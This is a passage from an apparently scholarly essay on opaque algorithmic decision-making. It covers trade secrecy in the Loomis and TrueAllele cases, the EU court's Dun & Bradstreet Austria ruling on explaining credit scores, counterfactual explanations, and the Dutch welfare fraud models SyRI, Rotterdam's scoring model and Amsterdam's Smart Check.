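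American courts have disagreed on this in cases about TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to give a murder defendant the program's source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer to let the defence inspect the code under a protective order. A similar order would have helped Loomis, because his expert could have recalculated his score. It would not satisfy Lazar, because the public would still know nothing about the formula.

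Idaho went further in 2019, when its legislature passed a law requiring developers of pretrial risk assessments to open the data and records behind them to public inspection. The law also lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores and bars developers from using trade secrecy to resist disclosure in a criminal case. Disclosure is unlikely to help people cheat when a score is based on age and past arrests, which nobody can change.

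Recent European Union rules address secrecy only indirectly. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban probably does not cover scores that also count past offences, and it concerns the basis of a prediction more than its secrecy. The EU's main ruling on trade secrets in automated decisions, also from 2025, arose from a credit dispute.

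COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) examines four years of its use at a jail in New Mexico, where researchers had last checked it in 2020. Studies like this meet the Wisconsin justices' demand for regular monitoring, but they measure accuracy across a population. A prisoner in Rodríguez's position would still need to see the formula to show that an error had changed his own score.

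In August 2025 the committee that oversees rules for the US federal courts published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to computer-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Lawyers could use the rule to challenge a secret program at trial. The rule would not have helped Loomis, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in federal or Wisconsin courts.

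## A credit score the applicant could not understand: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Loomis needed the weights behind his score, which his expert could have interpreted. Most people who fail a credit check have no expert, so a company could send them everything it has and they still might not learn why it turned them down. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the European Union's highest court had to decide what a company must provide instead.

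The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the operator did so on the basis of an automated assessment that her credit standing was too weak. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells such assessments to other businesses.

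CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). D&B had already told her her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that nobody could understand from this information how D&B had arrived at the score, and ruled that the company had broken the GDPR.

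The ruling became final, but CK got nothing from it. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that D&B had already done its duty, although D&B had sent her nothing new. She challenged the city before Vienna's Administrative Court, whose judges then had to work out what exactly D&B must hand over. They appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address
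- the mathematical formula
- the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a formula treats everyone in their thirties alike

The expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation against other cases.

The judges had reason to want a check because the score D&B had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The first score could not have explained the refusal, however well she understood it. In February 2022 the judges asked the Court of Justice how much she was entitled to know.

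### What the Court of Justice required

Lawyers had disputed for years whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman thought in 2017 that the right existed, Wachter and colleagues denied it, and Selbst and Powles replied that the GDPR's various rights together required explanation in practice.

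Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, the Court held in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Credit agencies therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by saying that they only supply a number and their customers decide. Otherwise, the agency would have no duty to tell applicants how it calculated the score, and the lender usually does not know.

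In CK's case, the Court reasoned that people can hardly exercise their Article 22 rights to put their point of view and contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for this person. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must describe concisely and in plain language the procedure and principles it "actually applied", even if its calculations are complicated. The person must be able to tell which of her data the controller used.

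A company can fail this standard by disclosing too much. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise hide its reasons in a very long document. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the applicant how far different data would have led to a different result. It also held that D&B must explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable score it had shown her.

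The Court did not adopt the expert's list, so it did not fully resolve the Vienna judges' worry that a controller could give incorrect information if nobody could verify it. The requirement to describe what the controller "actually" did makes an invented explanation unlawful, but it does not give CK a way to detect one.

The Court of Justice ruled more firmly on trade secrets than the court in Loomis's case did. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and may order full or partial disclosure. Austria therefore could not keep a statute that, as a rule, denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The weighing may limit what the applicant receives, but it should not leave her without any information.

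Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, doubt that the judgment helps consumers. They argue that by treating the formula as too difficult for CK, the Court also kept it from specialists who could have simplified it for her, audited it or helped her sue. The objection is strong, because people take contracts and X-rays they cannot read to somebody who can, and a consumer organisation that examined D&B's formula once could have advised thousands of people. The Court could have required both a plain explanation for the applicant and disclosure of the formula to an adviser she chose.

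### One refusal explained in four ways

An invented score shows how much depends on the form an explanation takes. Suppose a credit agency scores phone customers like this:

score = 40 + 3 × years at current address − 12 × missed payments

The phone company accepts anyone with at least 50 points. Jonas has lived at his address for two years and has missed one payment, so he gets 40 + 6 − 12 = 34 points, and the company refuses him.

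| What Jonas receives | What he can do with it | What he cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula and the pass mark | Recalculate his score and find every way of reaching 50 | Why a year at an address is worth three points |
| Two reasons: "missed payment" and "short time at address" | Check both entries for mistakes | How much each one matters, or what would be enough |
| "With no missed payments and four years at your address, you would have scored 52" | Check his payment record and plan for two more years | That time alone could be enough |
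| "With one missed payment and eight years at your address, you would have scored 52" | Plan to stay where he is for six more years | That a clean record would cut the wait to two |

Here the formula is easily the best of the four. Jonas needs only school arithmetic to use it, and he can see that removing the missed payment would leave him at 46, still below the pass mark. If the formula had several hundred terms, many of which affected one another, it would be useless to him. He also needs to know the pass mark, which the phone company sets and the agency may not know. Langenbucher and Bauer note that the pass mark in CK's case was not part of the proceedings.

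The agency has to decide which reason to list first, so the list is less neutral than it looks. Compared with a customer who has ten years at one address and no missed payments, Jonas loses 24 points on his address and 12 on the payment. If that customer had only four years at the address, Jonas would lose 6 points on his address and still lose 12 on the payment. The agency could therefore truthfully name either reason as the main one.

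The last two entries are *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change next time. A computer can produce them even for a model that nobody understands, by trying different inputs until the output changes, so they appeal to companies with complex models. The Court of Justice seemed to have this kind of explanation in mind.

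The usual rule is to report the smallest change that would have been enough, but someone must first decide how to measure the size of a change. If we count the facts changed about Jonas, the eight-year version is smaller, because it changes one fact and the four-year version changes two. If each year and each missed payment counts as one unit, the four-year version is smaller, at three units against six.

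Whoever chooses between these versions influences what Jonas does next. If he receives the eight-year version, he may turn down a job in another city to keep his years at the address. It gives him no reason to check the missed payment, which may be a clerical error. The four-year version draws his attention to the payment but could mislead him in another way. If the missed payment is genuine and stays on file, he will have 40 points in two years and the company will refuse him again. Both versions are true, but an agency with careless payment records would have a reason to prefer the eight-year one.

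Langenbucher and Bauer warn about this kind of selection. A company that alone has access to the model can pick the counterfactuals that make its decisions look best, and neither consumers nor independent observers can easily tell. They propose that a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, inspect the model and produce explanations in a standard form. Wachter and colleagues had recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, and Jonas would be better off with both measures.

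Giving Jonas both, however, could reveal the agency's scoring formula. He would then know that his own facts score 34 and that two other sets of facts each score 52. If he also knows that the score simply adds up points, he can solve three equations with three unknowns to get 40, 3 and −12. Langenbucher and Bauer say that reconstructing a whole model from such explanations is typically impossible. That is plausible for a large model but not for a short scorecard like this one. The scoring formulas that are easiest to explain are therefore also the hardest to keep secret, and courts will sometimes have to choose between the applicant's interest in an explanation and the agency's interest in secrecy.

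### Losing the ability to plan and to object

Even if Jonas's score is accurate and people with 34 points fail to pay their phone bills more often, he may still have a complaint if he cannot understand the score. Two philosophers have tried to explain what that complaint is.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to advance them within an institution's rules. A person who knows the rules can decide whether to pay off a debt before applying, or whether to apply elsewhere. After a decision, a person who knows how the institution treated her can point out a mistake or object that a rule is unfair. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is important enough to justify a moral right, because people depend on institutions that have power over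 them and that they cannot easily avoid.

CK lost both parts. She could not prepare a better application, and her only argument against the refusal was that she had also received a very good score. She advocated for herself with great persistence, but she spent years litigating to find out what she was supposed to argue about.

Bram Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) describes the loss as one of control. To shape their lives according to their own goals, people need to know which of their actions affect the outcomes they care about. An opaque decision leaves them without that knowledge. Somebody who does not know why she failed can try to improve everything at once or leave it to luck, and neither gives her much control. For Vaassen, this objection to opaque algorithms would hold even if they were accurate and unbiased.

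The two arguments call for somewhat different explanations. Reliable counterfactuals might satisfy Vaassen's argument, because they connect what Jonas does to what he gets. Vredenburgh's argument requires more, since Jonas cannot object to a rule that rewards staying put if he learns only how to comply with it. Both arguments also suggest that the explanation the Court of Justice requires comes late. An applicant who wants to plan needs the main rules before applying, but CK's right to ask about the logic did not help her until the operator had turned her down.

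Vaassen limits the concern about autonomy to life-changing decisions, and the refusal of a €10 phone contract may not count as one by itself. But a credit agency sells its assessments to many companies, so a factor that loses someone a phone contract can also lose them an electricity contract or a flat, and they may never connect the refusals. The Austrian privacy group noyb collected the records that one agency, CRIF, held on 2,440 people. According to datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, CRIF had passed on more than 28,000 scores about them, or between 11 and 12 per person on average. These people had volunteered for noyb's campaign and may not be typical.

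An explanation can also reduce a person's freedom, which is a harder problem for the autonomy argument. Once Jonas knows that moving house lowers his score, he has a reason to organise his life around the score. He has more control over the outcome than before, but only on terms the agency chose. Explaining a bad rule therefore cannot be the whole remedy, although that does not justify keeping him ignorant.

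### Whether contesting a decision can replace understanding it

Companies often object that people will game a score once they understand it. How serious this is depends on the factor. If Jonas learns that missed payments count and starts paying on time, he has become a better customer. If he learns that years at an address count, he can stay registered at his parents' house while living elsewhere and gain three points a year without becoming any more likely to pay. A company has the most reason to fear disclosure when its score relies on factors that merely correlate with paying on time, which are also the factors applicants have the most reason to question.

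The opposite objection is that the explanations are useless. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes several works from 2026 that support this objection. A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research meant to connect the law with technical methods of explanation mostly fails to do so. Researchers in Germany also argued that the most popular methods cannot, by their mathematical nature, show a person whether a decision was wrong. Jonas's case illustrates the problem. Both of his counterfactuals describe the formula correctly, and would do so even if time at an address had nothing to do with paying a phone bill. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues for "justifiable" AI instead, with credit scoring as its example. This is close to Müller's view that a refused applicant wants reasons that could justify the refusal.

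Joel Walmsley suggests another solution in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* (2021). Walmsley argues that when nobody can explain how a system reached its output, contestability may be an acceptable alternative, letting people at least challenge what they cannot understand. A patient can ask for a second opinion without knowing any medicine. Similarly, Jonas could ask an employee to ignore the score and decide again based on his payslips and bank statements.

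Review by an employee with the power to overrule the assessment would probably have helped CK more than an explanation of D&B's methods. The employee could have noticed her very good score and offered her the contract the same day. This remedy also suits people who lack the time or education to use even a plain explanation.

But contesting a decision works only if the second decision is a fresh one. If the employee sees only "34, refuse", Jonas has no argument to offer and the employee has no reason to depart from the score. The Court of Justice similarly held that people must understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it effectively. That seems too strong as a general rule, because new evidence can overturn a refusal even when nobody knows the reasons for it, but it is right about appeals in which the reviewer only checks the original calculation. Contesting also comes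 too late to help anyone plan, and it helps only those who complain.

Walmsley proposes contestability for systems whose inner workings experts cannot make transparent. D&B, however, had a formula and declined to explain it. If companies could meet their duty just by letting people appeal, those with explainable scores would have little reason to explain them.

### Rulings and new rules in 2025 and 2026

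Austria's Federal Administrative Court soon applied the judgment to another complaint against a credit agency, from 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency first denied making automated decisions and that the complainant's scores emerged only during the proceedings. The agency claimed a trade secret but, despite the court's repeated requests, never specified what was secret or submitted it for examination. In May 2025 the court gave the agency four weeks to provide an explanation.

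Regulators also acted on the SCHUFA ruling. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority decided a case in which an energy supplier had confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it within about a minute because of a score from the agency KSV1870. The authority barred KSV1870 from scoring the customer for automated decisions without consent. It accepted that the supplier's own automated check was necessary for entering into a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for failing to explain the process. In the same month, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for answering rejected credit card applicants with boilerplate.

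Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (August 2026) reported a much larger penalty, which the Dutch authority imposed after complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low ratings, without proper notice or adequate review by a person. Uber said it would appeal.

Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so companies can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that the EU's data protection authorities ruled out the crudest version of this in guidelines from 2017, which require human involvement to be more than "a token review". In CK's case, the Court of Justice relied on the same guidelines' advice that controllers should find simple ways to state their reasons.

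Two newer laws also cover decisions in which people play a real part. One of them, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, applies from 20 November 2026 and covers any credit check that *involves* automated processing of personal data. It lets consumers ask for human intervention and a clear explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights combine what Vredenburgh and Walmsley ask for. They would help a loan applicant such as Ana but probably not CK, because an ordinary phone subscription is not a credit agreement.

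Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a lender could not simply refer an applicant to the credit agency. Systems that evaluate creditworthiness count as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify and regulate these systems. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but depends on its classifications, so applicants may not be able to use it before then.

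The GDPR itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that member states had removed this change from a first compromise text. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and must still negotiate with the European Parliament. Britain has already moved away from the EU's approach. Since February 2026, its law has generally permitted significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records.

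## Scoring people without telling them: Dutch welfare fraud models

Loomis and CK both knew they had been scored. During the same years, Dutch authorities scored many people on welfare without telling them. An official might visit a woman's home to check for an undeclared partner, and she would not know that a computer had selected her. This is concealed use, in which decision subjects can't ask about a score because they don't know it exists.

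### How a fraud model chooses whom to investigate

Dutch municipalities pay social assistance to residents who have too little to live on. Recipients must report changes in their household or finances, and officials look for those who have not. *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a crude spreadsheet scorecard that more than a hundred municipalities used for two decades. In 2017, Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model built with help from the consulting firm Accenture. Lighthouse Reports later obtained a version of the model and worked out how it operated.

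The city gathered the files of people it had already investigated and labelled each file "fraud" or "no fraud". The computer built 500 decision trees from these files. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data and produces a number, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. To score a current recipient, the program combines the numbers from all the trees and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.

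Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients by score and investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. Some only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits, during which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even small mistakes could lead to a cut in benefits or a large repayment demand.

A fraud model trained on past investigations learns what distinguished the people investigators caught, and those people may differ from the people who cheat. Rotterdam's "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes.

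### SyRI and the Hague judgment

The national government had its own system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication"). Legislation from 2014 let bodies such as municipalities, the tax office and the benefits agency UWV jointly ask the social affairs minister to link their files on the residents of an area. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, debts, pensions and education. The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

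A processing agency replaced names with codes and compared the linked records with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and anyone above a cut-off became a potential hit. The agency then restored their names and passed their records to government analysts, who decided which people deserved investigation. The minister sent a *risk report* on each to the bodies that had asked for the search. The report could stay on a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could request it.

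The State gave the judges a few examples of warning signs, such as claiming one benefit as a single person and another as part of a couple. It refused to disclose the actual signs, the model or how officials had validated it, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. It also said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that did not learn from data, but the judges could not check this. They accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it. SyRI may therefore not have used machine learning at all, and nobody outside the government could find out.

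The government announced each project in its official gazette, and residents of one Rotterdam neighbourhood received a letter. No law required anyone to tell a person that SyRI had processed her data or that a risk report named her. She could ask to see the register, but she had little reason to ask unless she already suspected that she was on it.

Civil rights organisations sued, with the support of a large trade union. In February 2020 the judges ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect. They accepted that the State may use new technology against fraud. But they could not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report under this law, or how anyone could rule out that the model linked suspicion to poverty or a migration background. The government had used SyRI only in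 what it called problem districts.

The State had argued that a risk report had no legal consequences by itself, but the judges replied that it still significantly affected a person's private life. They did not require the State to always publish its models, and suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for secrecy, but SyRI had few of these. For example, the committee that advised the minister on each project was made up of representatives of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

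### Inside the Rotterdam model

Lighthouse spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe for models like Rotterdam's. Rotterdam eventually handed over its code and the trained model. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds, but a file of charts it sent accidentally contained the underlying records, without names.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, money problems and about 20 measures of language. Some were caseworkers' personal impressions, such as comments on a recipient's appearance.

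The training sample did not resemble the people the city was scoring. About half of the people in it were labelled "fraud", but when the city investigated people at random, it found violations in only about 21 per cent of cases. It had chosen many of the people it did not select at random because of anonymous tips, or because it was checking a whole group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. A representative sample of the same size would have included about 880 people under 27, but this one included 52. Even so, age influenced the score more than anything else, and younger people scored higher.

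To test a trait, the journalists made two copies of the data. For example, they made everyone in one copy a man and everyone in the other a woman, left everything else unchanged, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the high-risk range, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. Parenthood itself hardly raised scores, but parents were still heavily over-represented among high scorers because of other traits that tend to go with having children. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

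A fraud model is supposed to give higher scores to groups that break the rules more often, so these results do not prove that the scores were wrong. Lighthouse could not check whether these groups broke the rules more often, because it did not have the outcomes of the investigations. The stronger evidence against the model is the city's finding that it was only 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. If random checks find violations in 21 cases out of 100, checks on people selected by the model would find them in about 31, and more than two-thirds of those people would have done nothing wrong.

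Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and later said it had found similar bias that it could not remove. Its programmers had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed it had never used the code.

### What concealment adds to secrecy

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that in 1984 a divorced mother, Albine Grumböck, learned that a neighbour who worked for the local welfare office had been secretly recording her male friend's visits. The office cut off her benefits. Because she had found out what the neighbour had done, she was able to take the office to court, and she won.

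People in Rotterdam rarely had that chance. Government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an earlier Pulitzer Center report. When faced with a secret formula, Loomis hired an expert and CK complained to a regulator, but someone who does not know about her score has no reason to do either. The EU right to an explanation does not help her much if she has to request one.

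She also cannot compare her experience with other people's. If the 1,000 people investigated each year had known why they were selected, some of them might have noticed how many were young mothers or spoke poor Dutch. Instead, each could reasonably assume that a neighbour had reported her. The SyRI case reached court because Dutch law lets organisations sue to protect the interests of the people they represent, so no claimant had to know that SyRI had flagged her.

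Keeping the scoring secret also hides errors from the people who could correct them. Rotterdam's model stored each recipient's language as a number. Many people had the code 0, and the city admitted it did not know what this code meant. People with this code were over-represented among high scorers. They could have told an official what language they spoke if they had known it mattered. When an investigation found nothing, officials learned that the suspicion was mistaken, but not which entry in the person's file had caused it.

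Lazar's publicity requirement mainly protects the political community. When officials conceal their use of a model, the person scored also suffers a more personal loss, because she does not know that they have used this power on her.

The case for telling people why they were chosen for a check is much stronger when strangers search their homes than when officials request a bank statement. For a bank statement, there is some force in the argument that choosing someone for a check is not yet a decision about her, and that tax inspectors do not explain their choices either. The way officials choose also matters. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant for welfare, which was intrusive but singled nobody out. When a model is used to select people, they may have a good objection to the reason they were chosen.

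### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The State defended SyRI's secrecy by arguing that people who knew the warning signs would avoid them. This is the best argument for concealment, and it is right about some warning signs. But, as with Jonas's credit score, disclosure helps a cheat only if she can change a fact easily and without becoming more honest or more entitled to the money. Many of the facts that Dutch authorities have used can't be changed in this way.

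| Fact about a claimant | Could a cheat change it to avoid suspicion? |
|---|---|
| Age or gender | No |
| Passing the Dutch language requirement | Only by learning Dutch, which the city wants her to do |
| Claiming one benefit as a single person and another as part of a couple | Yes, by making the false claims match, though an honest claimant could use the same information to correct a mistake |
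| Address and number of housemates | Yes, by registering at a false address, at the risk of a further penalty |
| Household water use | Yes, by leaving the tap running |

The last entry comes from a project that began in 2005, in which officials in 65 municipalities compared recipients' water use with the households they had declared.

The facts that are easiest to game, like Jonas's years at an address, also tend to be weak evidence. Low water use, for example, may only mean that a family is careful. But some facts are excellent evidence until they are published. If investigators reveal that they know a certain bookkeeper sells false payslips, his clients will go elsewhere. Officials have a good reason to keep that kind of information secret.

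Welfare authorities can disclose a great deal about a model without helping anyone cheat. They can publish how often it is wrong, and for whom, and describe the people in its training data. They can also tell people whom an investigation has cleared that a model selected them. The Dutch State did not show even the judges in The Hague how it had validated SyRI, although a validation report that left out the warning signs the model looked for would not have helped anyone cheat.

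An agency also has reasons of its own to prefer secrecy. It acts on behalf of a public that cannot easily see how well it is doing the work, which economists call a *principal-agent problem*. Officials may put too little effort into avoiding pointless home visits, because these usually stay private while undetected fraud can end up in the newspapers. Secrecy protects officials from questions about accuracy and bias. Even honest officials may overestimate the danger of gaming because disclosure would be inconvenient for them.

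The model's record of errors helps to show whether the defence is sincere. A model that is only slightly better than random selection has little accuracy for cheats to destroy, so fear of gaming is a poor reason to hide it. The case for disclosure is even stronger if its errors fall mainly on one group. An agency with a good model and a real fear of gaming can show the details to an independent reviewer. It can also choose people at random, as Rotterdam did for some of its checks. It could announce this publicly, because knowing the method would not help anyone avoid selection.

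### Smart Check: an open system that still failed

Amsterdam tried to do better when it began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model for selecting which new welfare applications to investigate. More than half of the city's investigations were finding no wrongdoing, and officials hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often.

The developers chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so that staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 facts, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. The city described the system and the kinds of data it used in a public register of algorithms. That entry became the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*. The city also consulted its data protection officer,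 a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved.

The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its objections persuaded the city to use fewer facts and to leave out age. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

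In another methodology report, Lighthouse Reports describes how the city tested the first version on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications this version flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

| First version of Smart Check | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
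| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. To do this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality who had needed investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western nationalities.

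The gap between Western and non-Western applicants in needless investigations almost disappeared. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags grew, and full-time parents did worse than before. ProPublica and Northpointe had faced the same kind of conflict over COMPAS.

In mid-2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was meant to reduce the number of investigations but led to more, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

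The cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. A higher cut-off would have meant fewer investigations, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

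Openness helped here. The recipients' representatives could object before the pilot began, outsiders could check the city's results, and the city ended the pilot within months, whereas Rotterdam had used its models for about four years. But openness could not settle which measure of fairness the city should choose, or make the model behave on new applications as it had in tests. The Participation Council could argue against the project but had no power to stop it.

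Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Ending the pilot was still reasonable, since the model had not proved more accurate or clearly fairer, but doing so did not help the people whom caseworkers wrongly suspect. The city's public register entry is also out of date. It lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do.

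### A claimant's word against a score

*Epistemic injustice*, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, means wronging someone in her capacity as a person who knows things. In *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, Symons and Alvarado (2022) define it as wrongly giving a person less credit as a knower or witness because of her marginal or subordinate social position. It can happen even if she loses no money. Symons and Alvarado argue that opaque data systems are especially likely to cause it because people cannot question the results or get them corrected.

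Suppose an investigator finds two toothbrushes in Samira's bathroom, and she explains that one belongs to her sister, who stays at weekends. If he knows the model ranked Samira near the top for fraud risk, he may believe her less. Yet she may have ranked high because she is young and speaks poor Dutch, neither of which affects whether her sister stays over. Samira cannot point this out because she does not know about the score, and she may think she explained herself badly.

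An accurate score is evidence, and an investigator should consider it. But if about 31 in 100 high scorers have broken a rule, most have not, so a high score may be a reason to check Samira's story but is a poor reason to reject it. The injustice is giving the score more weight than it deserves. Lighthouse tested whom the Rotterdam model flagged, not whether investigators believed those people less, so this harm is plausible there but undocumented.

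Symons and Alvarado also discuss *hermeneutical injustice*, in which people struggle to understand a harm done to them or to put it into words. A recipient who blames her neighbour for an investigation that a model triggered has misunderstood her own experience. Her case fits the idea only partly, because hermeneutical injustice usually concerns people who lack the concepts to describe their situation, while she lacks only a fact that an official could simply tell her.

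The same injustice can happen to a group. Smart Check's project manager partly attributed the Participation Council's opposition to "too much emotion in that group". Yet the Council had feared that the model would discriminate, and in the pilot it did. Council member Anke van der Vliet said that recipients had always called the existing process discriminatory too. The city did change its design in response to the Council, but it seems to have trusted its own tests more than these people's experience.

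Formal rights may not repair this distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that, in a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, a hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly.

### Welfare scoring in 2025 and 2026

Campaigners in France have taken the national welfare authority to court over an algorithm that they say discriminates against people with low incomes and disabilities. The authority told Lighthouse that it had never checked its model for bias. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments and an immediate halt to the practice until a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

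Authorities that want to test for discrimination often may not hold data on ethnicity or other sensitive traits. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority has now accepted that the tax office may use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. This would help expose bias, but only if officials disclose what they find. In October 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that UWV's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. UWV's board had had an internal analysis showing this since December 2025. Whether or not a model contributed to these fines, a person who was fined could not have discovered the pattern from her own case.

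Concealment can be a problem even when the purpose is to help. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits service has used an algorithm to find parents who may later have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and has offered them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* reported that the service was still using the algorithm without having registered it, despite criticism from the national auditors in May 2025. The auditors had found that staff who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. A parent who told her adviser about a change at home may have been informing fraud investigators without knowing it.

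Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of many high-risk systems to inform people when a system makes or assists with decisions about them. Systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to welfare, or to reduce or reclaim it, count as high-risk. An agency might argue that a model which only selects people for investigation falls outside this description. Legislators have also postponed the duty until December 2027.

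## A pattern no expert can see: medical images and race

In 2022 a group of radiologists and computer scientists reported that neural networks could recognise a patient's race from an x-ray. They had the images, the software and every weight, but could not find out how the networks did it. This is complexity opacity, which remains even when nobody is hiding anything and experts can inspect the whole system. It is harder to remove than the secrecy around Rotterdam's fraud model. The city could have told people about that model at any time, and journalists who obtained the code worked out what it did.

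### How a network reads an x-ray

A computer represents an x-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Researchers often shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 50,176 numbers.

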